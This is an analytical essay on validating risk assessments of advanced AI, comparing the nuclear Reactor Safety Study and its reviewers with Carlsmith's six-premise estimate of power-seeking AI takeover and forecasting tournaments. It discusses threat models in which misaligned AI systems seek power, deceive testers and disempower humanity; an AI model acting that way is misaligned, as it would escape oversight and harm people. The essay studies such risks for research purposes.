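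As of December 2026, neither the Center nor anyone else seems to have published a full assessment made with the workbook or a study of its reliability. The Center released two alpha versions of the workbook, on 21 October and 19 November 2024, according to PRA for AI's release notes, which list a detailed case study of a foundation model as upcoming. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, which mentions the preprint of April 2025, still directs users to the second release. Wisakanto and colleagues report that experts from high-risk industries reviewed the framework and liked how it handles complex scenarios and uncertainty, but these opinions are not evidence that two teams would get the same result from it. The reviewers also recommended exercises to calibrate assessors before they start.

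*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for the most advanced AI systems nascent and says that the limits of expert elicitation remain underexplored. Jackson and colleagues describe the PRA for AI framework as robust and defensible, but they explain its method without citing any assessment made with it. They also report that workshop participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field.

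Studies of other rating schemes give a rough idea of how much agreement to expect. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight people rated threats that one rater had already scored. The severity bands calculated from their answers matched the original band in 111 of 120 cases. Agreement was very good, but the raters had an easier job than a PRA team. The researchers supplied the threats, so the raters did not have to think of any pathways themselves. The researchers also fixed the technical setting for each threat and asked for 21 specific judgements instead of an overall likelihood.

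*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports less agreement on a task that leaves more to judgement. Two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 in 30 instances. They gave identical scores in 60% of them and came within one level in 96.7%, though two people choosing at random would come within one level 62.5% of the time. Many of the disagreements arose where documents described a safeguard but the assessors could find no file that proved it was in use. A log that records the quality of evidence would expose such differences. The assessors settled ambiguous cases by giving the control the lower score, a cautious choice much like taking the highest estimate of risk.

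Agreement was far worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), where three experts rated the likelihood and severity of potential harm from mental-health AI. The study measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated, rather than from differences between raters or random error. It was 0.161 for likelihood and 0.186 for severity, and the study classed anything below 0.40 as poor. The disagreements were systematic and reflected different clinical frameworks. Comparing assumptions might explain such disagreements without resolving them, and taking the highest estimate would then favour whichever framework rated the harm most severely.

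A PRA team has more freedom than the raters in any of these studies because it chooses its own pathways before estimating them. In a direct test, researchers would give several teams the same system and documents, then compare both the pathways the teams found and the levels they assigned, before and after recalibration. If the researchers also told some teams that a safeguard was missing, those teams should report higher risk than the others.

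## The Reactor Safety Study and what its reviewers found

The PRA for AI framework adapts an engineering practice that was tested on a large scale in the 1970s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to know how often an accident would melt the core of a nuclear reactor and how many people would die as a result. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, gave numerical estimates of both and published the models behind them in a main report and eleven appendices. Outside experts later spent a year criticising those models.

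The difficulty resembled the one with AI harms, because US commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a core melting. Earlier attempts to estimate the probability of an accident had gone badly. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the NRC, recounts that some experts consulted for a 1957 report refused to give a probability, since any number would imply that somebody could know it. In the 1960s, a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year.

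Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, helped plan the new study. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" He recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. The study took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars.

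### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next, branching wherever a safety system may work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Rasmussen's team used fault trees to estimate the probabilities at the branches of the event trees. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of the two methods.

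Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the core then melts unless emergency cooling works. Emergency cooling fails if it has no electricity, which happens one time in 1,000, or if both its pumps fail. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the core melts, the building around the reactor fails to hold the radioactivity one time in ten.

| Event | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
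| Both pumps fail | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Emergency cooling fails | 0.001 + 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| The core melts, per year | 0.001 × 0.0011 | 1.1 in a million |
| Radioactivity escapes, per year | 1.1 in a million × 0.1 | 1.1 in 10 million |

The first two rows come from a fault tree and the last two from an event tree. The first row also assumes that the pumps fail independently, but a single maintenance error could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one pump failure in ten happens this way, the chance of losing both pumps rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900, and the chance of a melted core nearly doubles.

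Rasmussen's team traced thousands of accident paths in this way for two real reactors. The paths that ended in a melted core had a combined frequency of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the US expected to have by 1980. The team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, which puts the core-melt figure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year.

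The NRC summary compared these risks with more familiar ones. It estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance that a meteor would. It acknowledged that nobody could prove the team had considered every possible accident, but considered a missing one unlikely to change the overall risk significantly.

### What the Lewis group accepted

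The study team circulated a draft in 1974 and received about 90 letters of comment. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of regulation, found some of the consequence calculations optimistic but substantially agreed that the risk was very low. Morris Udall, who chaired a committee of the House of Representatives, told the NRC that the study had given a misleading impression of certainty. In 1977 the NRC then appointed seven experts to review it under Harold Lewis, a physicist. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it, and others were new to the dispute.

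The resulting *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the study a conscientious and honest effort and said its basic method was sound. The group thought the study was most useful for showing which kinds of accident mattered most. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down) contributed a good deal to the risk, and the group complained that the NRC's research and regulation had not caught up with these findings.

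Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the estimated core-melt frequency was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given little credit to operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which pushed the estimate up, but had probably underestimated common-cause failures, which pushed it down. Lewis's group was certain that a factor of five understated the uncertainty, but did not offer a better factor. Lewis said in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

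### Errors in the calculations

The sharpest criticism concerned a calculation about control rods, which stop the chain reaction when inserted into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a trillion. If one rod failure in a hundred disables all three, it is one in a million. The team treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is one in a billion.

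Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". Nobody had shown that the truth lay midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale, and the lower bound was absurdly low. The ordinary average of the two bounds is about one in two million, 500 times the team's figure. The group said it would have been better to report only a range with two believable bounds.

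Operating experience provided a partial check on the study's estimate for the shutdown system. Testers had found the shutdown system of an American-designed reactor in Germany out of order, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years. If monthly tests leave a broken system undetected for two weeks on average, the chance that it is broken when needed is about 1/659 × 1/26, or 6 in 100,000. That is four to five times the study's estimate. The discrepancy is far smaller than the 500-fold difference between the two averages because the study did not base its estimate for the whole system on those three rods alone.

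The Reactor Safety Study also made a mistake in analysing a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. The last four working pressure-relief valves failed after five and a half hours, and Rasmussen's team asked how likely they had been to fail sooner, when the reactor was hotter. A standard formula for random failures gave 63%. But the valves failed because frequent use had emptied their shared air supply, so the timing was hardly random. Lewis and colleagues noted that, by the same formula, a car that has just travelled 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next.

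In both cases, critics could identify the mistake because the team had published the model and its inputs. But the control rods attracted more criticism than their importance deserved. Lewis and colleagues explained that the mathematics was unusually well defined, whereas arguments about subjective judgements tended to end with each side saying the other was wrong. Explicit assumptions may therefore draw critics towards the parts of a risk model that are easiest to refute.

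Critics may also look harder for errors in one direction. Rasmussen's team smoothed its results by adding 10% of the neighbouring categories' probabilities to the probability of each category of radioactive release. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong", although it had little numerical effect. The smoothing raised the estimated risk, and they remarked that it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the risk instead.

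### How much the assumptions mattered

Several other choices had large effects on particular parts of the estimate. The table gives the group's calculations for some of them.

| What Rasmussen's team assumed | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation adds a fixed number of cancers, whatever the existing rate | Radiation multiplies the existing rate | 1.5 times as many cancers if the effect lasts 30 years, 4 times if it lasts for life |
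| People with high radiation doses get careful hospital treatment | They get minimal treatment | About 3 times as many early deaths |
| Other reactors resemble the two in the study | A reactor lacks one automatic pump control | Core melt is about 10 times as likely after a transient in which shutdown fails |

These factors apply to different outcomes, so multiplying them would not correct the overall risk. Two competent teams could have made different choices in each row. Lewis and colleagues thought the cancer data did not settle the choice between the two models. They criticised the study for leaving the model it did not use out of its uncertainty range, not for choosing the wrong model.

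The health estimates also show how a panel's membership can narrow a range. Rasmussen's team took advice from eminent physicians and biologists, but Lewis and colleagues found that the people making the estimates did not cover the full range of scholarly opinion. The stated uncertainty was therefore too small, which in Messick's terms is construct-irrelevant variance.

The study's coverage of common-cause failures was also limited, because it considered them mainly along accident paths that were already likely enough to analyse. A fire or an earthquake can make an otherwise negligible path important by breaking several unrelated systems at once, but analysts would miss this if they had already discarded the path. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed.

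Rasmussen's team concluded that earthquakes did not contribute significantly to the risk. Part of its calculation used the same geometric mean as for the control rods. Hsieh and Okrent, at the University of California, Los Angeles, did an independent calculation that allowed for mistakes in a plant's design and construction, and concluded that earthquakes might contribute significantly. Lewis and colleagues rejected the use of the geometric mean but said nobody had yet done the work needed to settle whether earthquakes were a significant risk.

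Rasmussen's team tried to validate its method by publishing 50 comparisons in which predicted and observed failure rates agreed to within a factor of four. But Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the successful predictions were for simple devices, such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on one component with a known rate. Agreement for these devices is weak evidence that the method works for a whole reactor, where the difficulty is in predicting how failures combine.

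### A published report that few could check

Publishing the study's assumptions did not make them easy to criticise. The printed study was nearly a foot thick, and Lewis and colleagues called it inscrutable. Each of them had tried to follow a subject through it and been sent from the main report to one appendix after another. The study often failed to label which probabilities came from experiments, which from models and which from judgement. Some readers also mistook medians for means, and so thought the team was predicting fewer failures than it was.

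Suitable critics were also scarce. Much of the country's expertise was in the reactor industry, where Lewis and colleagues suspected that people felt somewhat inhibited about speaking out. Comments about whether nuclear power was acceptable crowded out technical ones, and some of the NRC's staff had developed what the group called a "siege mentality". One reviewing company counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and said that 34 remained in the final version.

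Some of the requests would have been easy to meet. Several reviewers asked the team to label the deaths in the summary's graphs as "early fatalities", because the graphs left out later deaths from cancer. The team kept the word "fatalities" and explained the omission in a footnote. Lewis and colleagues thought the summary described the study poorly and had encouraged people to misuse the results.

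The NRC accepted the criticism in a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and said that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send out copies of the study only with the Lewis report and the policy statement attached.

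But the NRC also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. Staff could use the study to compare accident paths or alternative designs if they took the criticisms into account, but they could not use its probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision. On Messick's view, the NRC changed its validity claims without changing the numbers. It gave up the claim that the study measured absolute risk and kept the weaker claim that it could rank risks.

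### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The pumps in its secondary cooling system stopped, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve correctly opened to lower the pressure, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. Misled by their instruments, the operators turned off pumps that the core needed.

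Bartel credits the study with identifying that a small leak could lead to core damage. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, in which the pressure falls quickly and automatic systems can flood the core. During a small leak the pressure stays high, so the plant needs different pumps. The accident therefore supported the study's ranking of risks, the part that Lewis and colleagues had praised.

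The accident at Three Mile Island also revealed a path that Rasmussen's team had not identified, in which operators turn off pumps they need because they have misread an instrument. The comparison is imperfect because the reactor there had a different design from the two in the study, but an operator's mistaken belief about the state of the plant could matter in many designs and could defeat several safety systems at once.

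The reviewers had not done much better on this point. They identified human error as a weak area of the study but did not find a particular mistake. Lewis and colleagues were surprised by how few comments they had received on human error, given how much the results depended on it, and none of the seven was a specialist in the subject. They suspected that the study had missed some accidents in which human error was important, but they also thought it had probably underrated operators' ability to prevent or control an accident. They saw no easy way to weigh one effect against the other.

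One accident could not show whether the study's estimate of core-melt frequency was right. Over the 659 reactor-years that the Lewis group cited, the central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies about a 3% chance of at least one melted core. The top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, implies about 15%. If the partial melting at Three Mile Island counts as a core melt, it favours the higher figure by a little over four to one, which is some evidence that the central estimate was too low but far from conclusive.

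The accident also did not test everything the study had said about containment. Bartel notes that Rasmussen's team had expected the building to contain the radioactivity from severe core damage, and very little escaped. But the melted fuel stayed inside the steel vessel around the core, so the building did not have to withstand the more serious accident in which fuel escapes from the vessel.

### What later agreement can establish

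The criticism changed what researchers studied next. The NRC's research office started work on earthquakes, fires and human reliability, and the industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) began its own study of human reliability. In 1990, the NRC published an assessment of five plants that drew on 15 more years of data. Its results were similar to those of 1975 but suggested that the plants were somewhat safer. A German team had also obtained similar results for the Biblis plant.

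This agreement is encouraging, but the three assessments were not independent. The German team used much the same techniques as Rasmussen's, and the later American assessment built on the earlier one. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group who later directed the NRC's research, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident paths and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He is well placed to judge, but he bases his confidence largely on later studies of the same kind.

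The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* found that the two reviews agreed on most issues but not on the direction of the Reactor Safety Study's error. It concluded that the study had probably overestimated the risk, and that if it had underestimated it, it had done so by less than a factor of four. Lewis and colleagues had said that nobody could tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. Both groups could see the study's assumptions, so the disagreement came from how they weighed the errors against each other.

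Lewis and colleagues wrote that criticism does not guarantee that work is right, only that it meets the normal standards of the trade. They also held that no set of event trees could be complete in a mathematical sense, and that analysts should instead try to show, with reasonable assurance, that whatever they have left out is small. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could do even this for something as complex as a reactor, at least well enough to justify high confidence in a core-melt frequency far below the limit set by experience.

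The NRC's later policy allowed for that doubt. In 1995 the agency called for more use of probabilistic risk assessment wherever the methods and data were good enough, but as a complement to its older rules. Those rules require plants to have several layers of protection against specified accidents, even if they are calculated to be very unlikely.

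## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate and its reviewers

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises, gave each a subjective probability and multiplied them to get about 5%. He had nothing comparable to the known failure rates for pumps and valves that the Reactor Safety Study could draw on. Open Philanthropy also asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities for the same premises. Twelve of these reviews are public.

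### The argument in six steps

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. Power is useful for almost any objective, so Carlsmith worries that a system with the wrong objective will try to get it. In a 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he distinguished misalignment from incompetence by comparing an employee who cleverly steals the company's money with one who gives a poor presentation.

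| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: by 2070, it is possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
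| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: the loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. He put only 40% on premise 3 partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless a system deceived its testers. He put 40% on premise 5 because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far less than humans losing control.

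Carlsmith did not trust the overall probability very much. When he entered low and high values for every premise, it ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Assessors rarely report this kind of variation, some of which is construct-irrelevant. He also warned that the people he talked to most about AI risk were much more likely than others to be worried about it.

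### Where the reviewers disagreed

The table shows the reviewers' probabilities as percentages, ordered from the highest total to the lowest. Each reviewer gave the total separately, so it may not equal the product of their probabilities for the premises.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
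| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
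| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | none given | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest. Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because of two premises. His figure is 400 times lower for alignment difficulty and 80 times lower for disempowerment, a combined factor of 32,000.

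Nine other reviewers gave all six probabilities. When each reviewer's probabilities are multiplied together, alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for about 24% of the variance in the logarithm of the product. Timelines account for 19%, high-impact failures for 18%, catastrophe for 10% and incentives for 4%. The reviewers therefore disagreed most about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could recover from a failure, though settling any one premise would not resolve their disagreement.

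Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%, for almost opposite reasons. Wallace thought APS systems unlikely by 2070 but expected serious failures if they came and the other conditions held. The engineer thought such systems very likely but expected people to prevent serious failures. Their probabilities differ by a factor of nine for APS systems by 2070 and by a factor of nearly ten for serious failures. The matching totals hide these differences, and matching risk levels in the PRA for AI framework can do the same.

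The written reviews help explain the differences. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) argued that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so people might never get a warning. He also doubted they would heed one, because Covid-19 had cost about ten trillion dollars without leading to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did much less damage and still provoked a strong reaction. Neither precedent is close enough to settle the question, but both men could see that they disagreed about how governments respond to disasters as well as about AI.

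Some of the disagreement was about what the premises meant. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel wrote that he found it hard to give a probability for permanent disempowerment because he was unsure which outcomes would count. He asked about a world in which emulated human minds hold nearly all the power. Carlsmith answered that whether this counted depended on whether the emulations were considered human and how intentional the transition had been. The anonymous computer scientist's figure of far below 0.1% for premise 6 may also come from a misreading. Reviewers who interpret a premise differently are estimating different constructs, and averaging their answers would hide that.

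The reviewers' estimates were not fully independent of Carlsmith's either. Four of them gave exactly his figure of 80% for incentives, perhaps because they had read his report first. Rohin Shah, who was not one of the twelve reviewers, reported in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he entered his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he raised to about 4% after deciding that he had set premise 4 too low. His estimate is more independent than the reviewers', although he used the same premises and had read the same arguments.

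### The superforecasters' estimate

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later gave almost the same survey to a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results. The procedure was close to the Delphi method. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made final revisions in May 2023.

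| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers' range | Reviewers' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 70% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 90% | 65% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 73% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 57% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | under 0.1% to 100% | 90% | 40% |
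| Stated total | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 2.8% | 1% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | | about 14% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did and the last three much lower ones. The largest difference is on disempowerment, where their probability is an eighth of his. Many of them evidently expected dangerous systems but thought people would contain the damage.

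Their stated total is five times the product of their medians. They may still have reasoned consistently, because the median of several people's products can differ from the product of their medians. For the twelve reviewers, the product of the medians (about 14%) is instead about five times the median total (2.8%). Readers therefore can't work out what a panel's members believe about the overall risk if it publishes only the median for each step.

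The wording of the questions mattered too. The same group put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for APS systems. The two answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith left open whether the definitions justified so large a gap. One forecaster gave two sets of answers based on different readings of "strategic awareness". The original data listed another forecaster's estimates as 0.01%, but Carlsmith noticed that the forecaster's written review implied something else, such as "<.5% or 5%". Carlsmith could correct the spreadsheet because the forecaster had written down reasons.

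Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. The forecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how well their record on short-term questions predicted their accuracy on long-term ones. He also thought premise 6 was largely a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill gives little authority. Replacing their 40% for premise 6 with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so that premise explains little of the difference between their overall estimates and his.

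### How dividing a claim can lower the answer

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls Carlsmith's model conjunctive because catastrophe requires all six conditions. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough. Soares argued that conjunctive models tend to give answers that are much too low, an error known as the multi-stage fallacy. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each step will put it near 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares remarked that Carlsmith's 5% was close to the geometric mean of these two.

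People can make this error even when they are less uncertain. Suppose someone believes a catastrophe requires three steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, for a total of 51%. If they split each step in two, each new step must be about 89% likely to keep the same total. But 89% may feel overconfident. If they write 80% for all six steps, the total falls to 26%, even though their evidence hasn't changed.

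Soares's three-step estimate was 85% × 95% × 95%, or 77%. He then quickly assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises, expecting a lower product, and got 69%. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%, which may also include other routes to catastrophe.

Ignoring a shared cause can do more damage. Imagine that there is a 50% chance that governments and companies turn out to be careless about AI. If they are careless, there is a 90% chance that someone releases a dangerous system and a 90% chance that nobody contains it. If they are careful, both chances are 10%. Each step has an overall probability of 50%, so an assessor who treats the steps as independent gets 25%. The correct answer is 41%:

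0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

If someone has released a dangerous system, the world is probably a careless one, so the chance that containment fails rises from 50% to 82%. An assessor who still writes 50% has not accounted for the first step. If six steps all depend on carelessness like this, treating them as independent gives 1.6%, while the correct calculation gives 27%, which is 17 times as high. Carlsmith stated each probability as conditional on the earlier premises, which is the right form, but he acknowledged that people may struggle to fully imagine that those premises have come true.

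The total also leaves out catastrophes that occur when one of the premises is false. Carlsmith accepted that this makes it a lower bound and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points. His main examples were people building APS systems without strong incentives, and people getting alignment wrong even though it turns out to be easy. On his figures, there is a 13% chance that APS systems are feasible but the incentives are weak, and a 31% chance that the incentives are strong but alignment is not so hard. If 3% of those worlds end in catastrophe, the total rises by 1.3 points, which is within his suggested adjustment. About 12% of them would have to end in catastrophe to double his total.

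He also excluded harm from people who misuse AI and from misaligned systems that do not seek power. One commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a narrow definition can reduce an estimate by moving some risks into another category, and that this might give readers a false sense of security.

### Carlsmith's reply and his other versions

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims do require many things to go a certain way. For example, splitting a prediction into steps shows how unlikely it is that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He thought an argument should have as many premises as the subject requires, and that a common cause, such as general incompetence in governments, should be a separate premise. He agreed that such causes could matter but doubted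 that they linked everything. The technical difficulty of alignment, for instance, seemed to him largely unrelated to how well governments would respond.

This fairly answers the general objection, because estimating the conclusion directly can hide necessary steps, just as splitting it into premises can exaggerate them. It doesn't show that Carlsmith's own six probabilities were high enough.

Carlsmith's appendix contains a version with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, so the shorter argument did not give a higher estimate. But he had deliberately kept the versions consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. The check would have been stronger if someone who had never seen the longer version had made the shorter estimate.

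He also restated the argument in terms of safety. On the three-premise version, there is a 35% chance that APS systems are not feasible by 2070, a 42% chance that they are feasible but aligned ones are not much harder to build, and an 18% chance that aligned ones are much harder to build but people avoid catastrophe anyway. These add up to a 95% chance of safety. Soares objected that this repeats the same calculation for safety instead of catastrophe. Someone who put 50% on each of the three premises would get 87.5% for safety, which is the same as 12.5% for catastrophe.

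Soares suggested treating survival, rather than catastrophe, as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions held. If they survived in half of the remaining cases, the chance of survival would rise to 61%. Soares's version leaves out routes to survival, just as Carlsmith's leaves out routes to catastrophe. An assessor who worked through both would at least have two estimates to reconcile.

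### Which estimates changed

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to more than 10%. His essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains why the earlier estimate of 5% had bothered him. Combined with his 65% chance that people would build APS systems, it implied about a 92% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe if they did. When he tried to imagine facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised that he would be far more frightened than those odds warranted.

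He could notice this inconsistency because he had given the 65%; a bare estimate of 5% would have hidden it. But he corrected the total by comparing it with how he expected to feel, so the revision made his beliefs more consistent without adding evidence about AI systems. The revision is also less explicit than the original, because the note gives a new total but no new probabilities for the premises. He had told Soares that he was considering a higher figure for premise 5, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from AI is more likely to lose control altogether. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% alone would bring the total to 10%, but readers cannot tell whether he did so.

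Critique did not bring the reviewers' views closer together either. Thorstad, already the least worried of the twelve, later called his own estimate "too generous", according to Carlsmith. Garfinkel, however, said that the report's discussion of why people might knowingly use misaligned systems had changed his views more than any other part.

As a measure of the risk, then, the total is more open than an unexplained number but has little claim to be more valid. Estimates of the same six premises range from almost zero to more than three in four, and one assessor's answer varied tenfold with his mood. The separate probabilities are more useful because people can revise one when they learn something about it. Suppose that APS systems become feasible and everyone accepts that premise 1 is true. Dividing each total by the probability for that premise raises Carlsmith's original 5% to about 8%.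 Wallace's 2% becomes 20%, while the software engineer's stays close to 2%. (The calculation assumes that the date makes no difference, but Soares, for one, thought the odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070.)

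## Structured debate between forecasters who disagree about AI risk

Most of Carlsmith's reviewers wrote separately, so their estimates show how much informed people disagree but not whether a long debate would narrow the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice. In 2022 it gave experts and superforecasters four months to persuade one another about threats to humanity, with cash prizes as an incentive. In 2023 it asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to look for the causes of their disagreement. The estimates changed very little either time.

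### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, answered 172 questions, some about AI benchmarks over the next few years and others about human extinction by 2100. They forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's explanations. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants a reason to share their best arguments, which an ordinary forecasting contest discourages.

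At the end of the debate, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' estimates were about six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views. The two groups often agreed about AI developments in the next few years, which makes their disagreement about long-term risk harder to explain.

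Some readers blamed the format. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before and could not absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant complained that the experts included nobody with substantial knowledge of machine learning, and another that teams talked less as the months went by. Karger and colleagues suggest instead that people look for support for what they already believe when there is little danger of an embarrassing result, as with forecasts about 2100, which nobody can score for decades.

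### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

A second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), addressed most of the complaints about format. It describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, usually with a moderator, to find out what evidence would change their minds. The collaboration lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023.

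The researchers chose 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the researchers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

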